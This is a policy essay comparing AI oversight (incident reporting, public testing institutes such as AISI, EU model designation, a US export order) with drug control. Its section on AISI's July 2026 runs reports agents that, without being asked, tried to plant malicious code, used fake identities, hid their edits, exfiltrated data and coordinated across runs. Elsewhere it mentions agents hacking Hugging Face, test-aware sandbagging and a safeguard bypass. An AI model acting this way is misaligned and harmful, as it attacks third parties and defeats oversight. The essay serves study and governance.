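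A safe harbour would give companies less reason to withhold information. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, published in 2024, proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. The effect on victims depends on how far the protection extends. If it only stops courts from using a report as evidence, a victim can still sue on the basis of other facts. Full immunity for whatever a company reports would leave victims uncompensated so that the government could get the information. The narrower version seems easier to defend, though it offers companies less protection.

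California relies more on confidentiality. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary. Secrecy may encourage candour and keeps details of unrepaired flaws from attackers, but it also makes compliance hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests pairing confidential technical reports with public summaries of what happened, what harm followed and what the investigation did not cover, which would at least let outsiders see that a report exists.

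Employees can reveal what a company would prefer to hide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about serious dangers. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed. This gap matters because outside firms do some of the most sensitive work. One outside partner built the evaluations behind Anthropic's first four incidents.

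Whistleblowing also helps little when employees see the signs without realising what they mean. At OpenAI, one team noticed the message board in May and others investigated it in June, but nobody deliberately hid it from the leadership. To address this problem, OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

Outside investigators can check a company's account, but only within the terms they accept. At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, wrote a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failure, so their report is poor evidence about the company, though good evidence about the agents. Mission Local reports that they covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical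 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked only about 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the signals from May.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents using compulsory, voluntary and public reports. Lee and Hedlin would have an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors of AI companies. Either arrangement would stop a developer from setting the limits of its own investigation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

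Collecting evidence from the organisations that agents reach is the remedy closest to the drug system's independent laboratories. Their logs do not depend on the developer's honesty, and an agent that falsifies records in its sandbox may be unable to alter them. SB 53 already lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, but under the same narrow definition that applies to companies. A lower threshold would let an organisation in Hugging Face's position alert the state before anyone knew whose agents were involved. But victims can report only what reaches them. If a model can plan a biological attack but has only answered its developer's test questions, the evidence stays inside the company until someone else can test the model.

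## Assessment by public testing institutes

To avoid having to rely on developers' own reports, some governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models. In the European drug system, forensic laboratories identify a substance and the EUDA's Scientific Committee judges how dangerous it is. A testing institute does both jobs. Its staff design a test, run it on the model and work out what the result means for public safety.

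The British institute is AISI. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### A network that compares methods

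Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the network's mandate fairly well, since members work on how to measure what advanced AI can do.

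The network announced the findings of its first joint model-testing exercise at its founding meeting in San Francisco, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, for evaluators outside the companies. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, which is to decide what question a test is meant to answer, keep the settings and scoring comparable with other people's, work in stages to bring out what the model can do, and keep proper logs.

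The testing institutes' work resembles that of the EUDA's network of forensic and toxicological laboratories more than that of its Scientific Committee. Nobody in the AI network assesses a new model on behalf of all ten members.

The 2024 founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not oblige members to tell each other about dangerous capabilities they discover. Members only "plan" to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate". The UK and US institutes also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. EU countries, by contrast, have a legal duty to share what they learn about a new drug.

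### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is an example of an assessment by a public institute. AISI had already tested models on short hacking puzzles that each require one or two skills. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. But a real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack.

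One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. It was the first model to finish the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

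AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers, not on the industrial part.

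Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6. These ranges overlap so much that luck alone could explain the rise from 3 to 6. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version was more capable.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had been given access. The conclusion is limited to such networks because the test network is easier to attack than a well-run company's. It has no staff or software actively defending it, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. However, scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get better results from the same model.

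AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and put it inside a vulnerable network, so the 3 in 10 figure is not the chance that the model would break into a real company, let alone the share of its users who would do so. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often users ask for such attacks, how often the safeguards stop them and how well defended the targets are.

AISI's range also cannot measure the factors that correspond to a drug's spread, such as how many people can use the model or how many networks are as weak as the simulated one. Its results are comparable to the toxicology in a drug risk assessment, and someone else has to provide the rest of the assessment.

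### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI's other study began as a routine comparison of an old range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
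| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

A Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. It tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

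Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, and nine in 43, for Mythos 5 alone, is about 21%. Neither figure is a rate for products in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately left the internet open, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and not told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, which may have pushed it towards illegitimate ones. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

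The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent. Treating the runs as 122 independent trials, like patients in a drug trial, would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion even about AISI's own laboratory.

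The study does show that these models can do such things without being asked. AISI learned this by accident, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. That was much quicker than most of the developers' disclosures in 2026, but AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

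The episode also shows that an institute that assesses incidents can cause one. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and has asked METR to review the July case, though the two were still settling the review's scope when AISI published its account.

### How a model test differs from a chemical assay

Forensic laboratories can analyse a drug without the producer's permission, but an institute testing a closed model depends on the developer for access before release and for versions with the safeguards switched off. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI, the US testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, and developers had often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or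 removed.

Public testing institutes have an advantage over drug laboratories because they can examine an AI model before it reaches the market. But a company that agrees to one test can refuse the next, which gives an institute a reason not to antagonize it. The law can remove this dependence. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Institutes can test open-weight models without company consent or special legal powers, since they can download them.

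The access problem is different in China. Lee and Hedlin point out in Delo that the government has plenty of power over technology companies, but many of the best technical experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs.

Calibration is harder too. Chemists in two countries who disagree about a powder can check their instruments against the same reference standard and find out whose equipment is at fault. Two institutes that disagree about a model may have tested different versions of it, as AISI did with Mythos Preview within a few weeks. They may also have given the model different tools or put different amounts of effort into elicitation, and either can change a score a great deal. Institutes can also rarely share their tests with each other without worrying that the tests will leak.

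An open-weight model could partly substitute for the missing reference sample. Several institutes could run the same test on the same model weights and compare their scores, much as laboratories in other fields analyse portions of one sample. Agreement would show that the institutes had set up the test in the same way, but not that they were equally good at finding out what a stronger, closed model can do, which is the case that matters most.

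The remaining difference is that a model, unlike a chemical compound, may recognise a test and act differently. The evidence from 2026 is suggestive but hard to interpret. AISI could not be certain when the agents in its July study understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise, and it describes its findings so far as mixed. Anthropic's own review found that Mythos 5 had convinced itself that a real attack was taking place in a simulation.

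The Mythos 5 case suggests that testers may overestimate how dangerous a model is in ordinary use, because the model may do something it considers harmless when it thinks it isn't dealing with a real person. This would not be an overestimate if ordinary users also managed to persuade the model that their requests were fictional. People usually worry about the opposite error, in which a model behaves well in a test and badly afterwards.

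A model's ability to recognise a test matters less when the institute is measuring skill than when it is predicting conduct. A model that completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack has the skill, whether or not it believes the setting is real. A model that recognises a test could still do worse on purpose, which is another reason to treat its score as a minimum. AISI cannot infer from 19 actions in a test what the same model would do in an office, and asking the model is not much help. Eurasia Review warns against accepting an agent's fluent explanation of its own behaviour in place of tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected.

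### Money, publication and independence

The countries that make the most advanced models do not spend the most on testing them. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford's AI Index as quoted in Delo. Yet Britain's AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI. Published budget figures differ, particularly for the US.

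| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget in ABC News | About eight times the US figure | $10 million |
| Annual budget in Delo | Nearly $90 million | $15 million |
| Access to unreleased models | By arrangement with developers | By arrangement with developers |
| Direct regulatory powers | None | None |
| Publication of test results | Continues | Stopped in June 2026 |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times as many. The funding ratio fits the figures in Delo, and all three accounts agree on the rough size of the difference. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the US body more money and support.

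Neither institute can stop a release. The EUDA's Scientific Committee cannot ban a drug either, but the Commission has to respond when the committee finds a severe risk. Findings by the institutes create no such obligation. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the US government imposed export controls on them, and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. AISI has more influence within its own government, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

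In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd raised reports of such an order with the White House that month (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). The White House had removed CAISI's director in April after four days in the job, and his successor resigned within months.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They were to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a small office will get more attention,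 and perhaps more money, if it is closer to the president.

Both could be right. CAISI's trouble in the spring was that nobody had to listen to it, and a place in the White House might help with that. But the European drug system separates assessment from decision, which lets outsiders tell whether a decision follows from the evidence. A testing body that answers to the decision-makers could keep some of that benefit by publishing its results. CAISI is now neither separate from the decision-makers nor publishing its results, so it is hard for people outside the government to know whether it found something and was overruled or found nothing.

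### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake in each other's models, do not belong to the same testing network. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

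Neither quoted passage defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash would count as one, and who would staff each end of the line. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, describes the most obvious use for the line. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, the government responsible would need a way to persuade the other that it had not ordered an attack.

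The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), by 玉渊谭天, said in October that negotiators still had to settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It added that settling these questions is pointless unless the two countries first agree on what a serious risk is.

Even a well-defined channel for reporting incidents would miss most of what testing institutes find. If CAISI found that a new American model could take over a defended network on every attempt, there would be no incident to report yet, and the Chinese government would learn of the capability only if someone published it or used it. A drug warning system with the same limit would report poisonings but not new compounds found in seized packets.

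The two governments also agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, separate from the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States in September, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. UDN published the article before that date, so it does not confirm that the session took place. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would mean sharing methods and not necessarily results.

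The presidents met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement does not concern testing or incident reports.

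### Should one body assess for everyone?

The argument for a common assessor is much the same for AI as for drugs. Without one, the network's smaller members have to rely on whatever the larger ones choose to publish. The American case adds another argument, which is that a national institute can lose its director, its funding or its permission to publish when the politics of one country change. A body that answers to ten governments would be harder to silence in this way.

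AISI already does this job to some extent, since any government can read its public tests of Mythos Preview. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for some of their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This arrangement is convenient for other countries, but it depends on British taxpayers continuing to fund AISI and on American companies still agreeing to its tests.

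Security is the first reason to keep results national, and it is a stronger reason for AI than for drugs. Sharing chemical data on a new drug is fairly safe, because dealers already have the substance and the data mainly help laboratories to recognise it. A test report on a model might describe a working attack on real software or a way round the model's safeguards, which would help people who did not already have it. The Canadian institute in the network recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would be open about the purpose and method of a test but withhold information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and details of how they got past safeguards. Secrecy also protects the test, since a model trained on the questions may pass without having the ability.

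Developers have their own reasons to limit sharing. They provide unreleased models with the safeguards off, and each additional government that receives access or a detailed report adds to the risk of a leak. If sharing were compulsory, some developers might stop cooperating with the institutes that depend on their consent.

Governments also have a stake in the results. One stated purpose of the American testing agreements is to help officials understand "the state of international AI competition", and some of the tests take place in classified settings. An institute that measures both a rival's progress and the danger to the public will find it hard to publish one finding without revealing the other.

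These objections apply mainly to the details. An institute could tell its partners which version of a model it tested, under what conditions, what level the model reached and which safeguards were in place, without describing the attack. Eurasia Review proposes a similar record for incidents, covering the agent's original task and tools, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the event was detected and contained, its effect on outsiders and the conditions for resuming work. A form like this for capabilities would give a common committee something to assess. The committee would have to trust the underlying test or ask a second institute to repeat it. Repeating the test on a closed model would again require the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access.

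## From a warning to legal control

A testing institute's findings do not legally require anyone to act. Listing a drug or AI model in law on the basis of those findings imposes duties on people the law can identify, such as everyone who handles the drug or the one company that makes the model.

Nearly all the duties and penalties in the US Controlled Substances Act follow from how it classifies drugs, according to *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress. Once a drug is on one of the Act's five lists, called schedules, almost everyone who handles it, apart from the final user, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records, lock up stocks and report suspicious orders. An unlisted drug brings none of these duties, however dangerous it is, unless it counts as an analogue of a listed one.

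### Three ways to control a drug

The DEA ordinarily lists substances one at a time. It asks health officials for a scientific evaluation and cannot list the drug if they advise against it. Interested parties may comment and request a hearing, and a court can review the decision. This process can take years. Plaintiffs in a 2019 case said the average delay in deciding petitions to reclassify a drug was about nine years.

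Governments can also control a whole chemical class, including compounds that no one has made yet. The DEA did this temporarily in 2018 for a large group of substances related to fentanyl, and Congress did the same by law in 2020. Such a ban closes the loophole for altered molecules, but it may also cover compounds that are harmless or medically useful.

The quickest way to control a new drug is a temporary emergency order, which courts cannot review. The DEA can put a substance in Schedule I, the strictest category, for two years when necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", and can add a third year while it works on a permanent listing. It must give 30 days' notice and consider three of the usual eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health.

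In January 2026 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced that it intended to use this power on 2-fluorodeschloroketamine (2-FDCK), a chemical relative of the anaesthetic ketamine. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) reports that, since 2018, laboratories had found the drug in 52 seizures across 12 states and toxicologists had found it in three overdose cases, two of them fatal. Its pharmacology resembled that of ketamine and PCP, another dissociative anaesthetic. The agency called the drug's presence in the United States "widespread".

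Robert Rush, a lawyer who has fought several such listings, told the drug policy magazine Filter that this description "borders on the absurd" for 52 reports over eight years in a country of 330 million. He and other critics in Filter's *2-FDCK* also object that scientists get no hearing before their work on the compound becomes illegal. The Drug Enforcement Administration's answer to the first point is that common screening methods may miss 2-FDCK, so more overdoses have probably occurred than were reported. This is plausible, but it supports better screening as much as a ban. The order would also bind people who research or chemically analyze the drug, including those who could supply better evidence.

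Spain found 2-FDCK on its drug market in 2016, and the UN's drug commission voted to control it in March 2024. The DEA's notice came 22 months after that vote, partly because the health department's leadership changed and the DEA asked for its views again. The delay weakens the claim that the drug is an imminent hazard. But the vote also obliged the United States to control the drug in some form, so the critics' best complaints are about the missing hearing and the choice of schedule. The emergency power allows only Schedule I, so 2-FDCK, a relative of ketamine with three known overdose cases, would be controlled more tightly than ketamine, which is in Schedule III.

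### How the EU lists a model

The nearest AI counterpart to a drug schedule is the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act gives developers of these models extra duties and requires the Commission to publish a list of the models and keep it up to date. A model can enter the category in two ways.

The EU AI Act automatically presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones in capability if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. When the developer notifies the European Commission, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. Like legal control of a whole class of chemicals, the presumption covers models that nobody has built yet and requires no testing.

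The other way is designation, in which the Commission decides that a particular model belongs in the category even though it falls below the threshold. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, how well it adapts to new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
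- its reach, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

Several of these criteria measure a model's size or popularity, which is little evidence of whether it is dangerous. A widely used translation model could score highly on most of them. The criteria on autonomy and tools are more directly related to the hazard, and European Commission guidance notes that they can decide whether a model is designated. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that the Act's description of systemic risk also mentions the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

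The Commission can change the computing threshold and the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts as hardware and training methods improve. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which can be extended by another three. EU drug law also uses delegated acts, but to add individual substances to its own annex, so the Parliament and the Council can object to each addition. With AI, they can block changes to the general rule, but the Commission designates individual models on its own. This is probably sensible, because a model may be out of date before the two institutions have finished considering it.

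### Who can raise the alarm

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. Under the text of the law in SpringLex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must state the facts and reasons and give the developer's point of contact. A notification of a new drug doesn't need the manufacturer's address, which is usually unknown.

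*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts for the year from August 2025, before it gained full powers to investigate. But the panel that sends them was not appointed until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so no alerts could be sent for the first ten months.

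Suppose a small company trains a model on the answers of larger models, using 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. A panel member runs the model on a simulated company network, and it completes the whole attack in seven of ten attempts.

1. The panel sends an alert saying that the model seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk, and attaches the test results.
2. The AI Office informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may ask the company for documents or test the model itself.
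3. The Commission weighs the case under Annex XIII. The modest training run and the small number of users count against designation, while the attack results and the model's autonomy count in favour. It designates the model.
4. The company must now evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its servers from attack.
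5. Six months later the company may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Step 2 is the weak point. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but there is no deadline, so it could delay acting on an AI alert. EU drug law sets the Commission deadlines and requires it to explain a decision not to list a substance.

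The duties in step 4 leave the model on the market, but the Commission has separate powers to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to require its developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the EU, a listed model therefore comes under supervision rather than the criminal law that applies to a listed drug.

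By late November 2026 the Commission had focused more on questioning companies than on designating models. In August it sent requests for information on safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the panel helped to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had escaped containment. It also refers to first enforcement actions, without describing them. It mentions no alerts or designations, though there may have been some. A lack of designations would mean little for the largest models, which the computing threshold covers anyway, but designation matters for models the threshold doesn't cover, such as the hypothetical one.

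### The developers' private lists

The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies work as private lists. Each developer decides what goes on its list and whether its own model belongs there.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The company began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. Reaching "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale, triggered conditions on access but did not confine the model to the laboratory, as a comparison with Schedule I might suggest.

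Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its June 2026 safety assessment of Mythos 5 found that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that it had not reached CB-2. The judgment may be right, but it depends on how much help a model must give to reach CB-2, which Anthropic decided for itself.

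Outside testers can disagree with a developer in public, and its own staff can object internally, but neither group can appeal to anyone. Government is involved mainly through California's SB 53, which lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. This gives the developer's own list some legal force, but only until the developer rewrites it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause development.

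### Eighteen days in June

The United States has no general procedure for placing an AI model under legal control. In June 2026 it improvised one using export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

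Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. According to the legal website Lawfare, such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule would require.

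The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg printed the letter four days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Neither ground explains why these two models had become a problem three days after their release, and Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

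Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

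Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government never published its own assessment. But the claim is specific and includes the models' names, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If it is correct, the report showed that a safeguard could be bypassed, but not that this allowed anything especially dangerous. Commerce may have been unable to tell on 12 June whether the bypass was dangerous, which would be a fair reason to act first and investigate afterwards, as emergency powers are meant to allow.

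The scope of the order is harder to defend. The report was about Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was already limited to chosen partners. Nationality also has no bearing on whether the bypass works. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access, while a Canadian engineer who had helped build the safeguards would have lost it. As written, the order also barred AISI, which had helped test those safeguards before the launch.

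**Duration and lifting.** On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, because the government was satisfied with who would use it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers), which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

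The government lifted the order with conditions. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes the letter as seen by Reuters). These promises outlast the order and look rather like the duties that would have come with a listing, except that they bind one company and were negotiated privately.

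Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release. The user never sees the model's parameters or source code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that someone could copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. The essay argues that this is a weak reply because the rules already exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

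Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted the process set out in statute and decisions based on technical facts, and argued that banning models over such narrow bypasses would stop all new releases by every leading developer. It has since begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily someone could learn it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure. A scale written by the companies cannot replace a public assessor, but a similar scale would have allowed Commerce to at least state what it thought it had found.

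| | Emergency order on a drug (US) | Fable and Mythos order (US) | Designation of a model (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Imminent hazard to public safety | Interim control of emerging technology; risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Capability or impact equal to that of the most advanced models |
| Reasons | Published with the notice | Not published by the government | Facts and reasons in the panel's alert, if there was one |
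| Notice | 30 days | None | No fixed period |
| Length | Up to 2 years, plus 1 | 18 days | Until the Commission reassesses it |
| Ways to object | No court review | Negotiation; a customer's lawsuit | Reassessment after 6 months; EU courts |

The drug order comes with more notice and better reasons than the AI order did, but the person affected has less chance of getting it lifted. Anthropic resumed business in under three weeks largely because it could change its product, whereas a chemist can't add a safeguard to 2-FDCK.

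In the same month, the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence) issued a joint statement on AI. The statement was a warning and did not legally require any company to withdraw or change a model, much like an alert from the European Drug Alert System. A mistaken warning wastes some of its readers' attention and makes them trust the issuer a little less. The order took a product away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, so it needed stronger evidence than a warning would, but it seems to have been based on about the same amount.

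### Bans and conditions

A ban on possession suits a compound with no accepted use. The police can find the powder, a laboratory can identify it, and the person holding it has broken the law. It is much less clear what it would mean to possess an AI capability. Someone who uses a closed model through the internet holds only the answers. The developer holds the model's parameters, and so would a thief who stole them or anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model. Copies of an open-weight model are very hard to recall.

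Most dangerous capabilities also have lawful uses. The bypass that alarmed the government was, according to Anthropic, a request for Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws, and a conscientious programmer would make the same request.

Drug law can restrict a dangerous substance without banning it. Fentanyl, for example, kills a great many people but is also a standard painkiller, so it is in Schedule II. Manufacturers must register and stay within an annual quota. They must keep their stocks in a safe or vault that as few employees as possible can open, and patients need a prescription. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a closed system, in which the drug passes only between people the DEA has approved until it reaches a patient. Even Schedule I, the strictest category, allows federally approved research.

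Schedule II is therefore a better model for AI than Schedule I, and its conditions translate fairly well:

- Access. The developer serves the dangerous capability only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with Astra's full cyber abilities.
- Security. The developer protects the parameters from theft. The AI Act already requires this for models with systemic risk, and it is the counterpart of the vault.
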